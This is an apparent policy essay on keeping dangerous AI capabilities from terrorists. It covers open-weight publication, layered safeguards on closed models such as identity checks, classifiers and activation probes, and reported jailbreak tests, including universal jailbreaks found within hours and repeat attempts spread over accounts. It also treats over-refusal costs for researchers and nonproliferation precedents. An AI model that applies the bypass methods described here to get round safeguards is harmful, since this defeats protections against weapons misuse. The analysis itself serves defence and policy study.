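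They make an exception for frequently updated software such as Chrome, and events in 2026 partly support it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the engineers' improved methods of using them.

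Even frequent updates leave time for an attack. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and required only one click from the user.

Supporters of openness answer that defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics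 in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Mozilla's experience also weakens the case for publication, because its engineers got their help from a closed model. A developer can give defenders early access to a closed model without giving it to attackers. But the developer chooses who counts as a defender, and small organisations that could use an open-weight model without anyone's permission may not get access.

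Publishing weights also lets outside researchers scrutinize a model. AISI researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that a variety of open models makes it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information, and that government restrictions are currently a greater danger than open models. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* says AI is more like malware than uranium because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt. It recommends spreading open-source tools for defence and putting controls where people use AI.

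These are good arguments for publishing most models, including many that are useful for computer security. They are much weaker for a model with the skills of an expert virologist. A programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw in a day, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from a genetic sequence to official approval, and that was a record. Open models might speed up the research much more than the clinical trials or manufacturing. The red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose therefore covers the models whose publication is hardest to defend, and would not affect most open-weight models.

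### American and Chinese policy in late 2026

The American government encourages open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets officials examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House described the review process to AI companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Companies take part voluntarily, and American open-weight models are exempt.

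Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the White House's AI review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. It adds that officials might extend the review to open-weight models if those improve sharply. Nonproliferation would call for reviewing open-weight models first, because a company can correct a closed model after release, but testing before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight one. The exemption makes more sense if American open-weight models are well behind the closed ones, but either way, a review limited to hacking would miss a model with expert virology skills.

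Companies on both sides of the debate over open-weight models have a commercial interest in the outcome. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, organised support for a letter against "premature restrictions" on these models, which Microsoft and Palantir also signed. Anthropic declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that sufficiently capable models could help people use public information to make biological weapons, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Open-weight models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and compete with Anthropic's products, which is a reason to check both men's arguments but does not make either of them wrong.

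China's government has also promoted open models. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for supporting open-source AI, and the Manhattan Institute attributes part of Chinese companies' lead to state subsidies. Beijing let Moonshot and Z.ai publish Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 despite the models' hacking abilities. An agreement on virologist models would therefore require both governments to limit open models, which they now encourage.

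By November 2026 the United States had not restricted the use of Chinese open-weight models. To reduce American companies' dependence on China, officials were considering a rule that would make them disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule would not affect a terrorist who had downloaded a Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen.

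## Do safeguards on closed models keep dangerous help from terrorists?

The developer of a closed model handles every request before the customer sees an answer, so it has several chances to withhold dangerous help. Misuse safeguards are meant to keep a model's dangerous abilities from people who would use them to kill, and those abilities grow each year. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio gave the model its virology test with OpenAI's filters switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra correctly answered 57.8 per cent of the questions it did not refuse, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

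### The layers a request meets

The first layer of safeguards is checking who customers are before they use the model. A provider can ask for an email address, a payment card, or a passport and proof of employment. These checks catch people the company has already banned and discourage those who don't want their name on record. They miss people with clean records and people using stolen identities. OpenAI also rates accounts by risk, though a careful attacker will try to avoid looking risky. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), customers it considers riskier get a version of the model that refuses a wider range of hacking requests.

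Next, an input filter checks the request, usually with a classifier, a smaller AI model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. It catches explicit requests for help with a weapon, but has more trouble with a request that hides its purpose, or with a question about growing cells that a student and a terrorist might ask in the same words.

The main model, which has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, then either answers or refuses. Because it is more capable than the filter, it may detect a dangerous purpose that the filter missed. OpenAI tested this layer with requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent.

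While the model writes its answer, the developer can also watch the numbers inside it, known as activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples, and σ is a function that converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained such a probe at Anthropic on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not set it off. A probe is extremely cheap because the model has already calculated the activations. In their example it needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Its weakness is that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

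An output filter reads the answer as it appears and can cut it off mid-sentence. It catches openly dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. In an early test at Anthropic, however, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

The last layer is review after the model has answered. Software and staff look across many conversations for patterns that no single request reveals, and close the accounts of people who seem to be planning harm. OpenAI warns that a hacker can combine individually permissible steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products. Review is the layer best suited to detecting this, but by then the user may already have the answers.

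Bans work only as well as the identity checks that stop banned users from opening new accounts. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusal layer, as OpenAI's figure for Astra would suggest, and that no other layer helps. A user banned after three attempts has a 23 per cent chance of at least one success, but a user who can open ten accounts gets 30 attempts and a 93 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, but easy access to new accounts clearly favours the attacker.

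### What three layers are worth

Hendrycks and colleagues expect each layer to make up for the weaknesses of the others. Suppose that three layers each stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that half the requests that get past the first layer also get past the second, and half of those get past the third. The share becomes

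0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent,

which is 25 times as much. A developer could easily mistake the second case for the first, because each layer might still stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests when tested alone. Only a test of the whole system would reveal the difference.

The gap widens if the attacker keeps trying. Over 100 separate attempts, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 10 per cent in the first case and 92 per cent in the second.

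A single answer may not help an attacker much, however. OpenAI says it worries less about a single response getting past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps. If a plot needs 20 answers and each attempt has a 2.5 per cent chance of getting one, the attacker has to make about 800 attempts on average. The safeguards would block nearly all of them, which should give the developer reason to investigate.

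This argument fails against a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Someone who has one needs to defeat the safeguards only once and can then ask all 20 questions, so developers and government testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

How much real layers overlap depends on how developers build them. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two classifiers on conversations in which testers had tried to get forbidden answers. The larger classifier's scores matched the probe's less closely than they matched the smaller classifier's. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the smaller classifier, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. Adding a different kind of layer therefore seems better than adding another of the same kind. Some overlap remains, since the probe and the classifiers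 learned from similar examples.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public tests concern Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what people may and may not ask. For chemistry, it might allow an explanation of household chemicals and forbid help with buying restricted ones. An AI model uses the list to write many example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

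Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some testers extracted harmful information.

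The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks about chemical weapons. These succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude alone and less than 5 per cent of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. In 2025 the best evidence of strength therefore came from the prototype, which was not the system shown to be practical to use.

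Cunningham and colleagues tested how well one system resisted attacks and how much computation it needed. In their final design, a probe checks every conversation and passes the most suspicious 5.5 per cent to a classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The system combines the scores from both. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a serious breach if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

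| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
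| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The best-supported finding is that safeguards have become much cheaper. They once added nearly a quarter to a developer's computing bill and now add very little, so cost is a weak reason to leave them out.

The gain in strength is less certain. If the final system had been as weak as the older filters, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious breaches on average, with a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. An AI model graded the answers for detail, but nobody checked whether following them would work.

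Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of trying. That is encouraging, but paid testers may not be the best attackers. They also found none for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Getting past the filters can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues took two techniques like those that had defeated the older filters and applied them to ordinary graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and to 32.3 per cent with the other. A novice would struggle to tell which answers were wrong. But the difference between the two results suggests that attackers may find other techniques that reduce accuracy less.

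### How long experts need

AISI's staff act as skilled attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they had found one for every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

The time needed to bypass safeguards has risen sharply for the best systems. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model, but more than seven hours to bypass the later model's safeguards, which required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

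Seven hours is still only a working day, and a group with money could pay a skilled hacker for much longer. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. Expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which would let an attacker replace some skill with computing power.

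Safeguards against malicious hacking have had similar problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks carried out by agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

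Protection varies even more between companies than over time. AISI found that simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took many hours to break. Most systems were easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition that AISI analysed, differences in the models' general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attacks. Resistance depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences.

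A terrorist can choose the provider with the weakest safeguards. If four companies sell models capable enough to help with a plot and three of them have excellent safeguards, the public's protection depends largely on the fourth. This is the best argument for making safeguards a legal requirement, because a careful company cannot fix the problem by improving its own model.

### Giving dangerous abilities to fewer people

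A developer can limit who has access to a model instead of trying to recognise every bad request. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which it first gave to Mozilla, the security firm Palo Alto Networks and other selected defenders. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think such defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start.

OpenAI instead planned to sell its model Astra widely but limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, and later open them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a version that refuses to do this kind of hacking.

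Limiting access sharply reduces the number of people who can attempt misuse, but the trusted group is never completely safe. If a programme admits 5,000 people and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control of a login in a given year, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent. OpenAI includes stolen trusted identities among the threats it plans for. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring trusted users, even if they refuse their requests less often.

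Hendrycks and colleagues propose KYC checks for biologists, which are sensible. They would also keep safeguards on for new anonymous accounts but let developers remove them for business customers. That exemption would give a terrorist a strong reason to set up or join a company, and it would do little about a disgruntled expert at a genuine company. Their plan lets the developer withdraw access from anyone who tries to misuse the model, but the developer can hardly notice misuse if it has switched off the monitoring along with the refusals.

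AI may also make it harder to restrict specialised biological tools. SecureBio asked a version of Astra without biological refusals to rebuild six biological AI models from the papers that described them. Astra's copies reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for those built by GPT-5.6 Sol. Limiting access to a tool while publishing the paper that describes it may therefore offer less protection than before. This makes the safeguards on general-purpose models more important, since they may be what stops a stranger from using one to rebuild the tool.

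In June 2026 the American government imposed a much cruder limit. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, it banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, less than two weeks after an executive order had set up a voluntary review. Officials were responding to a vulnerability that, according to Anthropic, was common in many openly available models. They lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

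The ban was a fast way to try to keep AI from terrorists, but it also shut out people who were using the model for defence. If Anthropic was right about the vulnerability, anyone looking for it could have found it with a model the ban did not cover. Selective access does better on both counts, if somebody has decided in advance who should keep access.

### What researchers lose

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent sounds negligible, but refusals do not fall evenly. Suppose that people who study dangerous pathogens send 0.1 per cent of all requests and receive half of all refusals. The filters would then refuse

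(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ 0.1 = 25 per cent

of their requests, while almost nobody else noticed a problem. Nobody appears to have published the real figure for this group, although it would be more useful than the average.

Most of the people refused are harmless. If a service receives 100 million requests a day and refuses 0.05 per cent, it refuses 50,000. Even if 100 of the day's requests came from would-be attackers and the filters caught 95, only about one refusal in 530 would have stopped an attacker. A company that closed accounts after a single refusal would mostly shut out harmless users such as students, doctors and novelists.

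OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI also reports that the model itself refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor while handling dangerous ones more safely, so stronger protection does not always mean more wrongful refusals. Better classifiers can reduce both wrongful refusals and dangerous answers, but only up to a point. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist may send identical requests for help with a flawed experiment, and only knowledge of the user can distinguish them.

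Know-your-customer (KYC) checks make access depend more on who people are than on what they ask. A virologist at a large university can easily prove her position, but a scientist at a small clinic in a poor country, or one between jobs, may find it much harder. That scientist could lose access to a tool that would help most where colleagues are scarce. Developers could reduce this unfairness by accepting references from professional bodies and letting people appeal to a human reviewer. Both measures would cost money, but they would probably be less of a burden than refusing a quarter of a specialist's work requests.

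### Testing and liability

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test safeguards before release, as they do with nuclear reactors. They give a good reason for involving the state: much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. A company cannot easily judge whether an answer would help build a nuclear weapon if its staff may not know how one works.

American law did not go that far in late 2026, because the review created in June was still voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and reduce serious risks, but the developers do most of that testing themselves. Governments therefore depend heavily on developers' cooperation. This cooperation has been valuable, since AISI's attacks led OpenAI to strengthen GPT-5.5. But a government with legal powers could have insisted on checking the final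 version before release.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue against making tests compulsory at once because neither government nor independent testers could yet examine models before release on a large scale. They prefer to start with voluntary reviews by CAISI and expand its staff. They are also wary of a system like the one for medicines, in which developers would need approval before selling anything. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, had called for such a system after Mythos appeared.

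Mandatory testing need not include such a veto. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves reject licensing, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. A law could require developers to submit a model for testing, disclose the results to officials and repair serious weaknesses. It would also remove a reason for companies to withhold what they find. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that after the June ban, a company that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its own model may hesitate to tell the government, and nothing would compel it to.

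Hendrycks and colleagues offer liability as an alternative to licensing. If someone used a model to help build a weapon of mass destruction, the law would presume the developer partly responsible. Under ordinary negligence law, victims usually have to prove that a company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to their injuries. A presumption would leave them less to prove, and it would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards without waiting for an official to tell them how. It would most affect the developers of the poorly defended systems that AISI found.

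But the threat of liability is weakest for the worst disasters. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. A company that could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt would expect to pay only $50 million a year, a twentieth of the expected damage, and less if it were only partly liable. Investigators would also have to establish that the attackers had used its model. And the company might refuse too many requests, because it would pay for misuse but not for treatments that biologists failed to develop because it had refused to help them.

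Liability could work better for smaller attacks, such as those on hospitals' computers, because a company can afford the damages and logs may record what happened. For pandemics, testing before release is more dependable. Leicht and Phillips-Robins considered a major AI law unlikely to pass Congress in 2026. Without one, both ideas would remain largely proposals in the United States, which has the leading closed models.

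### Which attackers do safeguards stop?

A casual novice who asks one of the best-defended models for help with a biological weapon will probably not get it. He is unlikely to find a new jailbreak, a published one may no longer work, and persistent attempts should get his account banned. He has a better chance if he uses a less careful company's model or asks about hacking instead. Safeguards still matter a good deal against such novices, because people who act on impulse may give up when their first attempt fails.

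A persistent group can also hire an expert, buy accounts and wait for someone to publish a jailbreak. Paid testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one serious breach in Anthropic's final system, or almost two a minute for 1,736 hours. A bounty programme lets testers continue through thousands of failures, but a real customer who behaved that way should attract attention. The safeguards therefore slow such a group down and put it at risk of discovery, because its members have to get useful answers over many weeks without losing access. The safeguards probably would not stop a patient group with a skilled attacker, and how much they delay one depends on whether anyone is reading the alerts.

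State-backed teams can do what AISI's experts do, with more people and more time. They can also use stolen identities, or try to steal the weights and avoid the safeguards. A developer may still detect them and close their accounts, as OpenAI did with hackers linked to North Korea and Iran in 2024. But it would be unwise to rely on misuse safeguards to stop a capable state from getting what it wants from a model it can use as a customer.

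Safeguards on a closed model don't keep dangerous help from anyone who can use an open-weight model of similar ability instead. They matter only for abilities that open models lack. In hacking, closed models are ahead by roughly four to seven months.

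## What can Resolution 1540, Nunn–Lugar and the Nuclear Security Summits offer?

A government that licenses its own chips and tests its own models is still exposed to countries that do neither. States faced the same problem with weapons of mass destruction and tried three remedies. In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council ordered every country to outlaw trafficking in these weapons. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid to secure weapons in countries that could not afford to do it themselves. At the Nuclear Security Summits, held every two years, national leaders announced what each would do to protect nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Nunn–Lugar as a precedent for urging China to safeguard its AI chips.

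### Resolution 1540

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons deal mainly with governments. In 2003 a private dealer could still sell centrifuge parts from a country where the trade was legal, as some of A.Q. Khan's suppliers did. President George W. Bush asked the Security Council that September to close the gap. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the five permanent members negotiated an American draft among themselves before the ten elected members saw it. The whole negotiation took seven months, according to Ahlström, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession.

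Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), every state must:

1. refuse any support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them;
2. pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use such weapons;
3. set up domestic controls, including accounting, physical protection and export checks, to keep the weapons and related materials from spreading.

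The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states, including those that never joined the relevant treaties. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, points out that the resolution uses the words "all states shall" only for these three duties. The rest of the resolution has political weight but creates no legal obligation. A committee of the Council's members collects national reports on compliance, with help from a small group of experts.

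Most states have reported at least once on how they are implementing Resolution 1540. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) counts 185 first reports and 157 states with an official contact for the resolution. In August 2025, the United Nations counted 48 national action plans.

| Step | States | Share of the UN's 193 members |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a first report | 185 | 96% |
| Named an official contact | 157 | 81% |
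| Produced a voluntary action plan | 48 | 25% |

A report only describes what a government claims to have done. South-East Asia is a better test, because many AI chips pass through it. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, counts it as considerable progress that six of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN have passed export control laws. The other five had no such law 22 years after the Council made export controls compulsory.

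The laws that do exist can be useful for AI. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan, passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010. In July 2025 its trade ministry used that act to require a permit for sending high-performance American AI chips out of the country. Malaysia already had officials who issued permits and a law that covered unlisted goods, so it did not have to wait for a new treaty.

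### What critics say about 1540

Some critics object that the Council's 15 members in effect wrote legislation for all states, which normally choose which treaties to join. Ahlström asks what authority the Council has to do this. The Acronym Institute thinks the final text met many of the objections but that some distrust remained, perhaps because of the closed drafting. This distrust matters because the resolution depends on officials in nearly 200 countries who had no part in writing it.

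Enforcement is weak too. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the resolution does not require sanctions against a state that ignores it. Unlike the experts of other Council bodies, the 1540 experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unless someone asks them to. In March 2026 only six of the nine expert posts were filled and the committee had no chair. Any committee member can block the experts' proposals. Russia wants to keep the experts under strict direction, while the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept them away from regional meetings.

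Poor countries may lack the staff. Costa Rica is still writing its action plan, and more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended a workshop on it in April 2026. In March 2026, UN officials who help with such work told one another that money was getting tighter. A small state may have more urgent uses for its customs officers than looking for a type of cargo that almost never passes through.

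### A Resolution 1540 for AI

Some academics have called on the Council to extend Resolution 1540 to AI. AI has already come up in meetings on the resolution. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, Japanese and Philippine officials and companies discussed how AI and semiconductors cross borders in physical and intangible forms.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 would have to require states to license exports of powerful chips and punish trafficking in dangerous weights. The chip requirement would be easier to write, because chips are physical goods and most trading countries already have customs services. It would be most useful in places like Dubai in Khan's time, where smugglers relied on the absence of checks. Freight companies could help. DHL, which works in more than 220 countries and territories, told UNODA that it screens shipments, customers and suppliers against sanctions lists. Such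 screening would catch a known smuggler shipping servers, but not an unknown front company.

A law against trafficking in weights needs more care. It could criminalise knowingly transferring a listed model to anyone without permission. An exact copy is easy to recognise because its digital fingerprint matches the original's. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the law would have to cover altered and compressed versions too. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the seller knew what the file was, and proving knowledge was difficult in the cases against Khan's suppliers.

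Such a law would be incoherent if it ignored publication, because an employee who sold a dangerous model to one militia would go to prison, while a company could legally publish the same model and make it available to every militia in the world. If the law did cover publication, it would affect companies that the American and Chinese governments now encourage, and either government could veto the resolution.

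The existing resolution also covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A state could argue that a model with expert knowledge of virology counts as related technology, but a model that hacks power stations falls outside the text. AI's help to attackers is best documented in hacking, so even a broad reading of the resolution would leave out much of the present danger.

### Nunn–Lugar

Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its nuclear weapons spread over four new countries with collapsing economies. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* quotes Nunn's warning that the world faced either its greatest destruction of nuclear weapons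 or its greatest proliferation of them.

American money paid for contractors, equipment and training. The work began with missiles and warheads and grew to include guarding nuclear material, destroying chemical weapons and finding civilian jobs for weapons scientists who might otherwise sell their knowledge. NTI (2012), a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, records that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to remove all nuclear warheads from their territory.

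The Pentagon agency that ran the programme kept a public tally, and DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives its last results before most of the work in Russia stopped:

| Item | Starting number | Target | Achieved by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 9,265 | 7,616 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 1,288 | 926 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 652 | 498 |
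| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 40 | 33 |

These numbers are large, but most of them concern weapons aimed at the United States, including missile silos, which terrorists were not going to steal. DTRA also counts a warhead as "deactivated" once the missile that carried it has been destroyed, so the fissile material inside the warhead could still need guarding.

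Security upgrades are the better measure of progress in keeping weapons from terrorists. The scorecard lists improvements at 24 storage sites for nuclear weapons. On the programme's fifteenth anniversary, NNSA (2007), part of the American energy department, reported that it had secured hundreds of sites with enough warheads and material for thousands of weapons. These are the agencies' own figures, and better equipment does not prove that guards are vigilant. Still, sites that had poor locks and no proper inventory became harder to steal from.

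Nobody can know how many thefts this prevented. Between 1993 and 2014, Congress gave the energy department about $6.4 billion to protect nuclear material, an average of roughly $290 million a year. All the agencies involved together spent about $1.65 billion in 2013, and by then they were working in many countries outside the former Soviet Union.

### Why Russia agreed, and why it stopped

Russia signed the legal agreement behind the Nunn–Lugar programme in 1992, when it lacked the money and political will to secure its weapons on its own. The press soon reported that Russian nuclear material was on the black market in Western Europe. Accepting help was embarrassing, but losing a warhead would have been worse, because a stolen bomb could have been used in Moscow as easily as in New York.

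Twenty years later, Russia could pay for the work itself. It no longer wanted American contractors inside sensitive military sites, even if refusing them meant losing American funding. The two governments could not agree to extend the 1992 agreement, which expired on 17 June 2013. The United States would not continue without the agreement's legal protections, such as rules on who would pay if something went wrong. The two countries signed a narrower arrangement that left out Russia's defence ministry. In late 2014, after seizing Crimea, Russia told the United States it would no longer accept help securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

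Nunn–Lugar continues, and the wider programme now supports more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But it always needs the host country's consent. When the United States feared that Syria might lose control of its chemical weapons during the civil war, it could do little inside the country and helped neighbouring states guard their borders instead.

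### Paying for security at other people's data centres

The United States and China share an interest in guarding Chinese AI chips, since a terrorist who obtained them could threaten both countries. But the Nunn–Lugar bargain with Russia depended on Russian poverty. China's government and its large technology companies can pay for their own guards, and they would have at least as much reason as Russia to refuse American contractors.

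Help of this kind would also weaken MAIM by making the data centre harder for American agencies to sabotage. Chinese officials might instead suspect that it would make sabotage easier, since engineers who improve a data centre's security learn how its defences work.

Advice that needs no site visit avoids some of this. Hatz mentions Jeffrey Ding's proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks that prevent anyone without authority from arming a nuclear weapon. One government could give another the design of a comparable lock for model weights, and the recipient could build it without admitting foreigners to its sites. The recipient would want to check the design for hidden weaknesses first.

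Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) comes closest to the programme's practice of putting technical experts in touch with one another. It recommends including more scientists in unofficial and semi-official talks and having American national laboratories, Sandia included, help lead them. It suggests starting with Britain and Japan if work with China proves impossible. Sandia is recommending a role for itself, but the laboratories have relevant experience because they worked directly with Russian counterparts on securing warheads and nuclear material. Talks would cost little, but they would not pay for anyone's security, and money was the main attraction for Russia.

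Paid help makes more sense for organisations that are short of money. A university might hold a copy of a capable model for research, or a data centre in a poorer country might run one for local customers. Either could need hardware to limit outgoing data and staff to monitor the logs. A rich government could pay for the hardware and staff on the condition that inspectors can return. Arguably, the developer should pay instead, since it chose to put the weights there. A subsidy might also encourage it to place copies in riskier locations.

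The closest AI parallel to the Soviet collapse might be the bankruptcy of an AI company. Its staff, including the security team, would leave while creditors looked for assets to sell. A small emergency fund could keep paying the guards, take custody of the model weights and wipe the storage drives before an auction. It could also buy old chips that would otherwise go to unknown buyers. At an assumed second-hand price of $5,000 a chip, $400 million would buy 80,000. A permanent offer to buy chips would raise their price and reward people for collecting them, so it would be better for the fund to act only in emergencies.

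Finding work for former weapons scientists is a less useful precedent for AI. Russian physicists were tempted to sell their knowledge because their institutes had stopped paying a living wage. People who can train leading AI models rarely have trouble finding a job.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

In 2009, Barack Obama called for a worldwide effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington the next year. Forty-seven national delegations attended, 38 of them led by a head of state or government, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

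Commitments at the Nuclear Security Summits were voluntary. Each leader could bring a national pledge, which organisers called a house gift, and from 2012 groups of countries could offer a joint pledge, or gift basket. A senior official from each government, known as a sherpa, negotiated between summits. The voluntary pledges let willing states move ahead without persuading everyone else, and the next summit gave them a deadline for showing progress.

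In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, the White House (2016) counted more than 260 national pledges from the first three meetings and judged that governments had carried out over three-quarters of them. It credited the process with removing or diluting enough nuclear material for over 150 weapons, from more than 50 sites in 30 countries. Fourteen countries and Taiwan reported having none left. According to the Nuclear Security Summit website, operators also shut down or converted 24 reactors and isotope plants that had used highly enriched uranium, and countries installed radiation detectors at 328 border crossings, airports and seaports.

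*Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* (Davenport, 2016) reports that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 to 22. Only about 3.8 tons were removed or secured, or 0.2 per cent of a world stock of roughly 2,000 tonnes. Such a small share can still matter, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded store. If each country had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing material in a year, cutting the number of countries from 32 to 22 would lower the chance of at least one theft from 28 to 20 per cent.

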